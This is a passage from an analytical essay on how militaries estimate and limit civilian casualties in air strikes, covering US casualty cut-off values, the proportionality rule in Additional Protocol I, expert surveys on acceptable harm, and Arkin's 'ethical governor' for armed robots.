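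Time pressure makes both kinds of error more likely. The DoD Inspector General (2021) reported that vetting a target nominally takes intelligence agencies ten days, and that commanders may skip vetting for a fleeting target. For such targets, a forward observer or an aircrew may estimate casualties on the spot and report the estimate by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" that creates more risk.

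The method thus makes cautious assumptions about the people it counts but no allowance for several of the most common ways strikes go wrong. Whether the caution roughly offsets the omissions has to be determined from evidence, not from the formula.

### The rise and removal of the cut-off value

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, gave Defense Daily an account of how the limits began. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, a drone from the unit he ran was following the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar. Gersten says a lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida stopped the strike because four people near Omar might have been civilians, although Gersten's team was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove off, and American forces never caught him.

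Some months later, Central Command held a conference to set numerical limits in advance. Gersten explained that if the limit was 6 and there were 4 people near the target, the commander could go ahead and the lawyers would have to stand down. On this account, the limit was originally meant to give commanders permission and settle arguments in their favour, with restraint as a secondary effect at best.

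The limit in Iraq in 2003 was 30 expected civilian deaths. That July, The New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes that were each expected to kill more than 30 civilians, and that Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, had approved all of them. In the war against Islamic State, the usual limit was zero until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. The limit also varied with the target. Osama bin Laden would have had a limit of 30, Gersten said, while a low-level commander typically had zero. Israel has also set limits of this kind in Gaza.

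A limit of zero applies to the civilian casualties that planners predict, so a strike can comply with it and still kill civilians. In March 2015, American aircraft attacked an Islamic State checkpoint near Hatra, in northern Iraq, under a limit of zero. Central Command later concluded that the strike had probably killed four civilians. They were in cars that had stopped at the checkpoint, and the attackers mistook the cars for part of the target.

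Gersten, the deputy commander for operations in that war, sometimes needed a limit of 14 or 15 and would wake General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for it. By his account, Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". Together with Rumsfeld's 50 approvals, this suggests that the senior reviewer hardly ever stopped a strike. The limit may still have restrained lower-level staffs, if they redesigned or abandoned strikes to avoid having to ask. A record of approvals can't show whether this happened, because it leaves out requests that were never made.

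The Pentagon removed the civilian casualty cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman, Mike Howard, said the department had not found such values "to be either effective or useful". Commanders still had casualty estimates, but the method no longer set a number above which a decision automatically went up the chain of command.

David Deptula, a retired general who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, thought a limit of zero went far beyond what the law required. In his view, it prolonged the war and so gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He also argued that an enemy who knows nobody will strike near civilians has a reason to surround himself with them. Gersten objected that a fixed number cannot allow for the confusion of war, and that armies train commanders to make this kind of decision.

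Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, valued the limit because it forced commanders to discuss what harm was acceptable before entering a conflict. Chris Woods, director of Airwars, which investigates civilian harm, made a similar point about air forces, whose members rarely meet the people they endanger. He also said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less harm.

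That last claim is hard to test. The rules became looser at the end of 2016, and within months the fighting had moved into the crowded streets of west Mosul, where civilian deaths would probably have risen under any limit. Deptula's argument is also hard to test because it depends on how much the limit prolonged the war, which he did not estimate.

Garlasco sided with neither camp. Although he had spent years documenting civilian deaths, he thought the cut-off had served little purpose because nobody had shown that the estimates were right. This seems the most important objection, since a limit of 5 protects civilians less than it appears to if the true figure might be 15. But removing the limit did not make the estimates more reliable, and commanders still receive them. Holewinski's case for the limit also partly survives, because even a poor estimate can make a commander stop and ask someone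 else.

### Averages and accumulated harm

Even when the estimate is accurate, a limit on expected civilian deaths can't distinguish between very different risks that have the same average. One strike might be certain to kill one civilian, while another might have a 90% chance of killing nobody and a 10% chance of killing ten. Both have an expected toll of 1, so a limit of 1 treats them alike.

A 10% chance of ten deaths has the same average as one certain death, but a commander may reasonably treat the two differently. Ten deaths at once could turn a town against the force, or show that the attackers had misunderstood what the building was for. To take this into account, the commander would need to know the probability of ten deaths as well as the average. Most of the danger in such a strike lies in the unlikely outcome, which is also the hardest part for analysts to estimate.

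The limit also applies to each strike separately. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes, each expected to cause 0.5 civilian deaths. The expected total is about 500 deaths, but a limit of 1 would not send any of the strikes to a higher authority because each estimate is below 1. Rounding up under the 2015 instruction would raise each estimate to 1, which still does not exceed the limit.

All 1,000 would exceed a limit of zero, because any positive estimate rounds up to at least 1. Strikes that receive a "low" result at Levels 1 to 4 would not exceed it, because the analyst never produces a number for them. If each of 1,000 such strikes had a 5% chance of killing one passer-by, about 50 people would die without appearing in any estimate.

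Commanders could deal with much of this by using the Level 5 figures they already have to keep a running total of expected deaths for the whole campaign, and comparing that total with what the campaign had achieved. They could not use the total to judge whether any particular strike was justified, but a commander who had approved 1,000 individually small risks could see how many deaths to expect from them combined.

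Running totals of expected casualties matter more as estimates get faster. The Pentagon says a newer software tool, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, has made the estimation process more streamlined and automated. If software lets the same staff assess ten times as many targets, the expected toll can rise tenfold even if the risk of each strike stays the same.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

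An estimate of 0.5 civilian deaths per strike is an average, so analysts can check it only against many strikes. If the estimate is accurate, 400 such strikes would kill about 200 civilians. If investigators counted 600 deaths, the estimates would be too low by a factor of three, and analysts could correct the tables. The same calibration test applies to an operator who rates aircraft as 95% likely to be hostile.

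The Pentagon has resisted publishing such figures. Howard told Defense Daily that civilian casualties have many causes, including the enemy's conduct, so it was generally not practical to produce statistics isolating how well one tool reduces them. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the non-profit CNA who had co-written a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff in 2010, strongly disagreed. He said such statistics were practical and necessary, given the differences researchers had seen between predicted and actual harm.

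The two men were partly answering different questions. Howard is right that it would be difficult to prove how many lives a tool has saved, because that requires knowing what would have happened without it. Checking whether its predictions are accurate is much easier, because it requires only the prediction and a reliable count of the dead. A useful prediction should allow for the enemy's conduct, among other things.

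Better casualty estimates could make commanders either more or less restrictive. Defense Daily also reported the argument that correcting estimates that are too high would free commanders to attack without a false concern about casualties, while correcting estimates that are too low would protect civilians. Garlasco made the same point, which should appeal to an officer who shares Deptula's view of the zero limit.

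Garlasco said that ground investigations had stopped in 2015 and that the Pentagon no longer talked to victims and witnesses as it once had, so in most cases nobody compared expected deaths with actual deaths. He had investigated air strikes in hostile territory for the UN and thought the Pentagon could do so too.

Investigating only the strikes that draw complaints would produce a misleading comparison. It would miss unreported deaths, as well as the many strikes that harmed no one, which belong in the average. Investigators would do better to visit a random sample of sites, including some where the estimate was "low" and nobody had complained.

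The DoD Inspector General examined targeting in Central Command's region from June 2015 to November 2019. It found that the command had followed its procedures for choosing and approving targets, but that its records of civilian casualties after strikes might contain errors and omissions. It warned that without complete records the command could not learn the right lessons. The published report is heavily redacted. Its legible parts describe checks on whether staff followed the rules, but no test of whether their casualty estimates were accurate, and estimates can be consistently wrong even when staff follow every step of the method.

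### American policy to 2026

In 2021, reviews of a 2019 American strike in Syria that killed civilians put the Pentagon under pressure to change. Austin, by then Secretary of Defense, approved a plan to reduce civilian harm in August 2022, and the department followed it with an instruction to all its commands in December 2023. According to Military Times' *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*, the 52-page instruction covers both preventing harm and dealing with its aftermath. While officials were drafting it, Holewinski expected it to concentrate on investigations and compensation, which she did not regard as "real protection".

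The programme also included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was to collect lessons and help commands apply them. In March 2025, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon under Pete Hegseth planned to close the centre and the policy office for civilian harm. Congress had written the centre into law, so the department could cut its staff and funding more easily than abolish it.

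The 2023 instruction was still in force on paper after those reports. The *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) sent to Congress in 2026, presents it as the current procedure. Each regional command must have a cell that assesses reports of civilian harm. The annual report gives no staffing figures for these cells and does not mention any cuts or a numerical limit on expected casualties.

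According to the Department, American operations in 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243, all in three air strikes in Yemen. Officials were still assessing 15 other reported incidents there. They judged that the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 had caused no civilian casualties.

| Strike in Yemen, 2025 | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 25 |
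| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 171 |
| Saada, 28 April | 68 | 47 |

The document's figures for Saada are inconsistent. Its table gives 68 killed and 47 injured, the figures used above, but the text below the table gives 47 killed and 68 injured. If the text is right, the year's death toll falls to 132 and the number of injured rises to 264. The table is more likely to be correct, because the Houthi authorities, who control Saada, had also reported 68 dead.

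The counting rule also affects the total. The Department includes an incident if American forces "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. If ten incidents each had a 40% chance of having killed five civilians, the expected toll would be 20, but the official toll would be zero. At 60%, the expected toll would be 30 and the official toll 50. Whether the rule mostly undercounts or overcounts depends on how much evidence the assessors can collect. For the three Yemen strikes, they interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites because the areas were contested.

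The count also depends on who qualifies as a civilian. The Department listed no civilian casualties in the Western Hemisphere in 2025, although American strikes on boats alleged to be carrying drugs had killed more than 100 people there by the end of the year. It referred readers to the legal definitions of "civilian" and "combatant". The total excludes anyone the military has classed as a combatant, even if the classification was wrong.

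New evidence can change a count years later. The same document adds eight deaths from a January 2018 ground operation in Iraq, after an assessment that did include interviews and site visits. It also adds a teenage boy to the two civilians the military had already acknowledged killing in an April 2018 strike in Somalia. Anyone comparing predictions with official counts in 2019 would have used figures that were too low in both cases.

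Two strikes account for 148 of the 153 deaths in 2025, or 97%. When harm is this concentrated, the accuracy of the estimates for a few strikes matters far more than that of the typical estimate. The Department did not publish those few estimates. Congress therefore cannot tell from the report it received whether commanders foresaw and accepted the 80 deaths at Ras Isa or whether the estimation method failed.

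## The legal test of proportionality

The law of war permits some attacks that the attacker knows will probably kill civilians, so proof that commanders had foreseen all 80 deaths at Ras Isa would not settle whether that strike was lawful. Under the rule of proportionality, such an attack is lawful only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military gain. In June 2007, American special operations forces targeting a senior al-Qaida commander attacked a compound in Paktika, Afghanistan, and killed seven children. *When Do Their Casualties Count* (Roblyer, 2009) quotes a news report in which officials said the military had known that children were there but had thought the target worth the risk.

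### The rules in Additional Protocol I

States wrote the proportionality rule into Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Before applying it, an attacker must distinguish military targets from civilian ones. He may attack enemy fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and objects that contribute to military action and whose loss would bring a definite military advantage. Under Article 50, he must treat a person as a civilian if that person's status is in doubt. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for houses, schools, places of worship and other objects in normal civilian use.

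Even when the target is military, Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits an attack that a commander should expect to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains that the rule covers only incidental harm, meaning harm from an attack on a military objective. Aiming at civilians is unlawful however large the military gain.

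Article 57 also requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. The attacker must warn civilians if circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. These precautions are required even when an attack is proportionate. A strike expected to kill five civilians might be proportionate but still unlawful if waiting until evening would have spared them without reducing the military advantage.

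The rule applies to an attack, which is generally agreed to mean something larger than a single strike and smaller than a whole campaign, according to *Reflections on "Incidental Harm"* (2018). Public arguments often use the ratio of civilians to fighters killed in a whole war instead. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL's Proportionality Rule* (2025) reports that in December 2023 an Israeli military spokesman, Jonathan Conricus, called a ratio of two civilians killed for every Hamas fighter "tremendously positive". Such a ratio cannot show that the attacks in a war were proportionate, because it averages the worst attacks with the best and counts actual deaths rather than the deaths that commanders should have expected.

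More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. Proportionality still binds them because it is also a rule of customary law, which consists of rules that states follow because they regard them as legally binding. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) states that the United States accepts most of the Protocol's targeting rules as customary.

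In the 2016 edition of its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law requires attackers to presume civilian status in cases of doubt, though it did rule out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". Schmitt, a law professor, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, thought the denial was wrong. In July 2023 the Pentagon rewrote the passage and told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It did not specify how certain commanders must be to set that presumption aside.

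Some states that have joined the Protocol do not read it literally either. When they ratified it, Britain and France both declared that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops, and the British manual applies the presumption only in cases of "substantial doubt".

### Whether it is an expected-value rule

Much of the proportionality rule resembles an expected-value calculation, because the attacker compares expected harm with anticipated advantage before the attack. An attack may therefore be lawful even if it unexpectedly kills 50 people, or unlawful even if by luck it kills nobody. Investigators may consider only the information available at the time, as Broude and Levy (2019) note in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*. In its commentary on the Protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists factors that affect the danger to civilians, including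 the accuracy of the weapon, the weather and the skill of the crew, all of which change the probability of harm.

Lawyers disagree about how to use that probability. In the Tallinn Manual 2.0, international experts set out how the law applies to cyber operations. A minority of them thought that less probable harm should count for less. Most thought that harm should count in full if it is expected and not at all if it is merely speculative. The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare sets the threshold for expected harm at "more likely than not". A 40% chance of killing ten civilians would count as four deaths on the minority's view, but as none if harm must be more likely than not. A 60% chance would count as six deaths on the minority's view and ten on the majority's.

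Schmitt and Schauss side with the minority, because the alternatives either exaggerate unlikely harm or ignore a real risk. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal had argued similarly in the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general. They wanted a target's value weighted by the chance of hitting it, and civilian harm weighted by its likelihood. This seems the better reading, because an all-or-nothing cutoff at 50% would let a planner ignore a 49% chance of killing a hundred people.

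The legal rule can take expected values as inputs, but it compares them differently from an expected-value calculation. Someone maximising expected value would reject any attack whose expected harm outweighs its expected gain, even slightly. The legal rule forbids an attack only when the harm is excessive, which the Harvard experts took to mean a "significant imbalance". If both could be measured on one scale, and the expected harm was 12 and the expected gain 10, the law would probably permit an attack that the calculation would rule out. The treaty does not specify whether the attack would still be lawful if the expected harm was 20 or 50.

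There is also no agreed scale for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, some delegates objected that the rule compared incommensurate values, meaning values with no common unit. They feared that an attacker could always claim enough military advantage to justify the deaths. People can still judge extreme cases without a common unit. Hardly anyone would accept 500 civilian deaths to destroy one truck, or reject an attack on an enemy's supreme headquarters because it might injure one passer-by. But people need a common unit, or something like it, for the cases in between.

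Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli legal scholar, has suggested measuring military advantage, as far as possible, in lives the attack would save. This could work for a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town. It is much harder for a bridge that enemy troops may cross next month, since destroying it might shorten the war by a day or make no difference. Even a good estimate would not settle how many foreign civilians a commander may kill to save one of his own soldiers.

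Schmitt and Schauss break the probability of gaining the military advantage into the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the attack will kill the target, and the strength of the link between that death and the intended effect. Suppose a rebel commander is 90% likely to be in a building, a bomb has a 70% chance of killing him if he is there, and his death has a 30% chance of disrupting his group. The attack then has about a 19% chance of disrupting the group (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.3). If his deputy could take over within hours, that chance falls to almost zero.

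American staffs have tables and a five-level procedure for estimating civilian casualties, but the treaty prescribes no comparable method for estimating military advantage. An attacker can therefore weigh a discounted number of civilian deaths against the full value of a dead enemy commander, as if the attack were certain to succeed. Kremnitzer warned of a tendency to exaggerate military advantage and suggested asking, as a check, how many of one's own civilians the enemy could acceptably kill for a similar gain.

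The legal standard is what a reasonable attacker would conclude in the same circumstances, which leaves what the ICRC called a "fairly broad margin of judgment". A calculation or a casualty cut-off value can inform that judgment but cannot replace it. Graham (2018), in *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value*, warned commanders not to treat the cut-off value as even presumptive proof that an attack is proportionate. Neugroschel (2019), a US Navy lawyer, argued in *The Danger of a Perfect Strike* that cut-offs stricter than the law also carry a risk, because they could become a new legal norm.

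### How certain an attacker must be

Read literally, Article 50 would forbid attacking a person whenever any doubt remained. Armies have never fought that way, and most lawyers accept that an attack can be lawful despite some doubt, though they disagree about how much.

Schmitt and Schauss argue that no single threshold exists. The more valuable the target, the more doubt an attacker may accept. They put this as a formula, in which an attack on a doubtful target is lawful if

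An attack passes an expected-value test when the value of the intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, is greater than the value of the harm if the target is civilian, multiplied by the probability of that harm.

Let p be the probability that the identification is correct, and assume the weapon is equally likely to kill the person either way. Write W for the harm of killing a civilian and M for the value of the intended effect, reduced if killing the target might not achieve it. The chance of a kill then cancels out, which leaves the basic engagement threshold:

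p > W / (W + M).

Schmitt and Schauss describe their views as tentative and insist that nobody should apply their formulas mechanically, because the values cannot be measured. Still, their account of target identification has the structure of an expected-value rule, more clearly than the proportionality rule does.

In its 2009 guidance, the ICRC wrote that the acceptable level of doubt depends on the intelligence available, the urgency and the harm a mistake is likely to cause to the attacker's own forces or to protected people. Under a fixed threshold, an attacker would need to be as certain about the driver of a suspected truck bomb seconds from a barracks as about a suspected army clerk asleep at home.

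But the formula can also permit attacks on people who are probably civilians. If M is four times W, the threshold is 20%, so an attacker could lawfully kill a man who was four times as likely to be a civilian as a fighter. Schmitt and Schauss accept that a very valuable target can justify "a significant likelihood of misidentification". They require evidence that amounts to more than speculation, but a 20% probability could easily meet that requirement. This result is hard to reconcile with a treaty that requires attackers to treat people as civilians when their status is in doubt.

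Defenders of weighing a target's military value against doubt about his status draw an analogy with proportionality, where a large advantage can justify more civilian harm. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because Article 51 mentions military advantage, while Article 50's presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt does not. The drafters may have wanted the attacker to settle who the target is before considering how useful it would be to kill him. That order also makes practical sense, because an officer who badly wants a target dead is the person most likely to overrate both the target's value and the evidence.

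Schmitt and Schauss also never add together the harms in the two formulas. The identification test counts as harm the chance that the target himself is innocent, while the proportionality test counts the chance of killing bystanders. An attack might therefore pass each test narrowly even though its total expected harm to innocent people would look excessive.

Geoffrey Corn, another American law professor, proposed tiers of proof borrowed from the US law on police searches. A soldier would need only reasonable suspicion for ordinary enemy troops and equipment, probable cause for objects in normal civilian use, and a preponderance of evidence for civilians who seem to be taking part in the fighting. Unconventional targets far from active fighting would require something like clear and convincing proof. Soldiers could learn these tiers more easily than a formula, and a target's value would not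 reduce the proof required. But the scheme requires the same proof for everyone in a tier, whether the suspected fighter is digging a hole by a road or about to detonate a bomb.

Governments can also require more certainty than the law does. In 2013 the United States adopted a policy requiring "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt.

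### An 80% probable combatant

The legal argument is partly moral. On a simple expected-value view, a soldier should choose the option likely to lead to the fewest innocent deaths. Philosophers who start from individual rights object that a civilian keeps a right not to be killed even when killing him would probably lead to fewer innocent deaths overall.

Suppose a soldier sees a man who is 80% likely to be a combatant. Nobody else is nearby, the shot is sure to kill, and there is no time to learn more. In one version, the man poses no immediate threat, but if he is a combatant, sparing him will later lead to 0.5 innocent deaths on average. In the other, if he is a combatant, he is about to kill five people. The expected number of innocent people killed by the shot is 0.2 in both versions.

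| Rule | No immediate threat | About to kill five people |
|---|---|---|
| Count all innocent lives equally | Fire: saves 0.4, costs 0.2 | Fire: saves 4, costs 0.2 |
| Count killing an innocent person as ten times as bad as failing to save one | Hold: 0.4 against 2 | Fire: 4 against 2 |
| Adil Haque's variable standard | Probably hold | Probably fire |
| Require 95% certainty in every case | Hold | Hold |

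The weight of ten and the threshold of 95% are invented. Schmitt and Schauss's formula gives the same results as the first row if a target's value is measured only in lives saved, but they would also count other military effects.

Haque, a legal scholar and philosopher, starts from the premise that killing an innocent person is morally worse than letting one die. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his view, a soldier who sees armed men posing no immediate threat must be "reasonably convinced" that they are insurgents before attacking. If the men seem about to attack a similar number of people, the soldier must be "reasonably confident". If they seem about to attack many more, a "reasonable belief" is enough. Haque did not attach percentages to these phrases, so matching 80% to any of them is a guess.

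Haque also requires the evidence to be weighty enough to justify forming a belief at all. Suppose two men are each rated 80% likely to be fighters, one because observers watched him for three days and the other because 80% of the men in his district are fighters. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, but Haque's condition would probably protect the second man, because the soldier knows almost nothing about him. An expected-value theorist can reply that more information would be more valuable in the second man's case, but that doesn't protect him when there is no time to gather it.

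Seth Lazar, who also writes on the ethics of war, argues that killing someone is worse the more likely it is that the victim is innocent. He would rather adapt decision theory to respect rights than set a fixed threshold of certainty. The second row of the table is a crude version of that approach. It still uses a sum, but it treats killing someone differently from failing to save them.

If soldiers fired at 100 men like the one who posed no immediate threat, they would kill 20 innocent people and save 40. An expected-value theorist would point out that the 40 are also innocent and would die if the soldiers held their fire. A defender of rights would answer that the soldiers themselves would kill the 20, who had done nothing to make themselves targets, while someone else would kill the 40. If that difference matters at all, comparing the number of deaths is not enough. But if killing an innocent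 person counts ten times as much as failing to save one, as in the second row, then 40 people die to keep soldiers from killing 20, which is also hard to defend.

A fixed threshold avoids the need to choose a weight, but a soldier who needs 95% certainty before firing must hold fire even when he is 80% certain that a man is about to kill five people. Like a casualty cut-off value, the threshold also applies to each strike separately, so it does not limit how many civilians die over a whole campaign.

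The moral argument does not settle what the law is. Schmitt and Schauss criticise Haque for using concepts from outside the law. But their own approach requires a value for the harm of killing a civilian by mistake, and no lawyer can assign one without taking a position on the question Haque raises.

### How officers make the decision

In the dissertation that cites the Paktika raid, Roblyer ran two experiments in which American military officers and defence civilians decided whether to approve a planned attack. He varied the value of the target, the estimated number of civilian casualties, and whether the participants' side was winning or losing the war. A more valuable target and a lower casualty estimate both increased support for the attack, which is consistent with the proportionality test.

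When the choice was hardest, with a valuable target and many expected casualties, participants who had learned that their side was losing were less sensitive to civilian harm and more likely to support the attack. Roblyer had predicted this from prospect theory, a psychological account in which people take greater risks when they face losses than when they are ahead.

Roblyer looked for the same pattern in six years of data from the second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. He compared the deadliness and location of Palestinian attacks in Israel with the number of civilians harmed in Israeli operations, and found it throughout the period. The pattern could have other explanations, because a deadly bombing may lead to more military operations, or to operations in more crowded places, even if commanders weigh civilian lives exactly as before. The experiments are better evidence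 that the weighing itself changes, because participants judged attacks that he had designed.

The effect may not be an error. Destroying the same headquarters may be worth more to an army close to defeat than to one that is winning, and the law lets a commander take that into account. But it does not let him give a civilian's life less weight because his side is losing. Both sides in a war can believe they are losing, so civilians may get the least protection when the fighting is at its worst.

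### How many deaths experts would accept

*The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) tested whether experts agree on how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies. The Israel Democracy Institute published the report in Hebrew. It covers 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. A peer-reviewed version followed, *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020).

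Each participant read about two possible attacks by a country defending itself against an unjust invasion. One target was the invader's military headquarters, and the other was a fairly small air base. Both were near a densely populated area, the same advantage could not be gained with less harm, and the opportunity would probably be gone the next day. The researchers varied the order of the two cases and whether the attack was in the past or the future, and told some participants that about 30 civilians would die.

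Participants who considered the target legitimate could allow the attack only if it killed no civilians, allow it at almost any cost in civilian lives, name a maximum number of deaths, or say that they had no reasoned answer. Academics and officers chose the two extremes less often than the public did, which suggests that they understood the principle. The numbers they named varied enormously:

| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
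|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| American public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

At least half of the academics who named a number would thus accept a strike on the headquarters that was expected to kill 100 civilians, while at least half of the officers would reject it. A quarter of the academics would accept at most 50 deaths, and another quarter would accept 500 or more.

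Specialising in law or philosophy made no real difference to the academics' answers, and neither did combat experience to the officers'. Answers did vary by nationality, with American academics and officers naming higher numbers than their counterparts elsewhere and disagreeing more among themselves. For the headquarters, the middle half of the American officers' answers spanned more than five times their median. Academics outside the United States agreed most closely, with the middle half of their answers spanning 1.15 times their median.

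Both expert groups tended to allow more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, although the officers' median was the same for both. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016), an earlier experiment, also found that 331 legal experts responded to relevant facts when judging targeted killings. In the later study, irrelevant details had no detectable effect on the officers but influenced the academics about as much as they did the public.

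Two limits of the study make the disagreement harder to interpret. First, only 82 of the academics and 123 of the officers named a number for either target. Experts who think the law cannot be put into numbers presumably declined, so the table describes those most willing to try. Second, participants were told that nobody could predict exactly how the attack would affect the war. One may have imagined that destroying the headquarters would end the invasion, and another that it would cause a week of confusion, so they could name very different numbers while valuing lives in the same way. In a response printed with the study, Kremnitzer named such differences as one source of the disagreement, along with the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions. Fixing the military gain, for instance at 200 lives saved, would show how much participants still disagreed about how many civilian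 deaths that gain could justify.

But commanders face the same uncertainty about military gain in a real war, so the spread probably shows roughly how much their judgements would differ. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute, in *Study Reveals*, that military value would have to be multiplied by some coefficient to give a permitted number of deaths, but that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

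Amichai Cohen, a law professor who also responded to the study, thought it addressed the wrong question. In his view, the drafters left "excessive" vague on purpose, and the rule protects civilians by making commanders gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He noted that international courts had convicted people of causing excessive harm only when they had also neglected precautions. It is much easier for a court to check whether an officer looked at the surveillance video than to judge whether 60 deaths were too many. But a commander who has taken every precaution still has to decide whether the deaths he cannot avoid would be excessive. *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), a philosophical article on the study, expresses doubt that experts can give him practical guidance and turns to virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person deciding.

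The results pose a problem for using software to apply the rule by copying expert judgement. Researchers have written programs to compute proportionality, and such a program needs an exchange rate between civilian deaths and military advantage. If its designers used the median answer for the headquarters, it would allow 125 deaths based on the academics' answers and 50 based on the officers'. Using the mean would be worse, because one extreme answer can distort it. The officers' mean for the small air base was 30,888, and the spread of their answers matches what one reply of three million among 99 would produce. The program would apply its figure consistently, which might be better than leaving each strike to whichever officer is on duty, but the figure would depend on the designers' choice of whom to ask and how to average the answers.

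Copying experts is more defensible where they agree. A program could learn that a headquarters justifies more risk than a small air base, or flag an attack that nearly all of them would reject. Where they disagree, more data would not reveal the right answer. After a strike, investigators can check whether the target was identified correctly and whether the casualty estimate was accurate, but the outcome cannot show whether the correct limit was 50 or 125.

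## Software that weighs military gain against civilian harm

Experts disagree widely about how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify, but someone must choose an answer before a program can decide whether an attack is proportionate. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports on an early attempt to build such a program. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had spent three years designing an artificial "conscience" for armed robots, with funding from the US Army Research Office.

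### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin named the central component the ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out. Its rules are logical conditions. One prohibits an attack if the software has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Rules from the law of war stay in a long-term memory, which takes two keys to change. Rules of engagement for a particular mission go into a short-term memory.

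A proposed attack must pass four checks, in this order:

1. The software's certainty about what the target is must reach a threshold that the staff set before the mission.
2. No prohibition may apply.
3. At least one rule must require the attack.
4. The software must find a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected harm acceptable for that target.

If the attack fails a check, the robot holds fire and carries on with its mission. The governor also reports any rule that blocked the attack, so that a person or the planning software can try something else.

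The first check is an engagement threshold. The second departs from expected-value reasoning, because no military gain can outweigh a prohibition. The third makes the governor stricter than American rules of engagement, which mostly permit force without requiring it.

For the fourth check, the software starts with the most effective weapon and goes through every position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition. For each remaining position, it calculates "carnage", which combines damage to buildings with casualties, and it keeps the position with the lowest figure. If that figure is too high for the target, the software repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapons are left, it blocks the attack.

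Because the search stops at the first acceptable weapon, it can miss the least harmful attack. Suppose the limits allow two civilian deaths, the most effective weapon would kill two civilians, and the next most effective would kill none. The governor selects the first weapon without testing the second. The legal duty of precaution would call for the second weapon, if it would achieve the objective.

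A table sets the limits. It ranks the military necessity of destroying a target from 1 to 5 and gives the most collateral damage that each level can justify:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The table works like a casualty cut-off value, except that exceeding the limit blocks the attack instead of sending it to a higher authority. Arkin's team called the entries purely hypothetical. At level 5, the table allows even the highest category of damage, so it sets no upper limit for the most important targets, although the legal rule of proportionality applies to them too.

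The team demonstrated the governor in a simulation, with a drone that would otherwise attack every enemy it identified. The targets had a necessity of 2. In the first scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack. In the second, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor rejected positions from which a bomb would damage either building, then allowed the attack from one where it would damage neither but might kill the people in the taxi.

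That result depended on treating the deaths of the taxi's occupants as "low" collateral damage, the most that level 2 allows. The search covered weapons and positions but not times, so it could not find the option of waiting for the taxi to leave.

### Machines without fear

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argued that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. He expected them to have better sensors, combine information faster, and act without anger or panic. He cited a 2006 US military survey of soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents.

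His point about self-preservation is the easiest to put into numbers. A soldier facing a possible gunman might consider his own death as bad as killing a civilian by mistake, in which case he would shoot once he was more than 50% sure of the threat. If losing a robot is only a hundredth as bad as killing a civilian, that threshold rises to 99%, and the robot can hold fire until someone shoots at it. This works only if nobody else is at risk. If the robot is guarding a platoon, missing a threat can again get soldiers killed, so the threshold falls.

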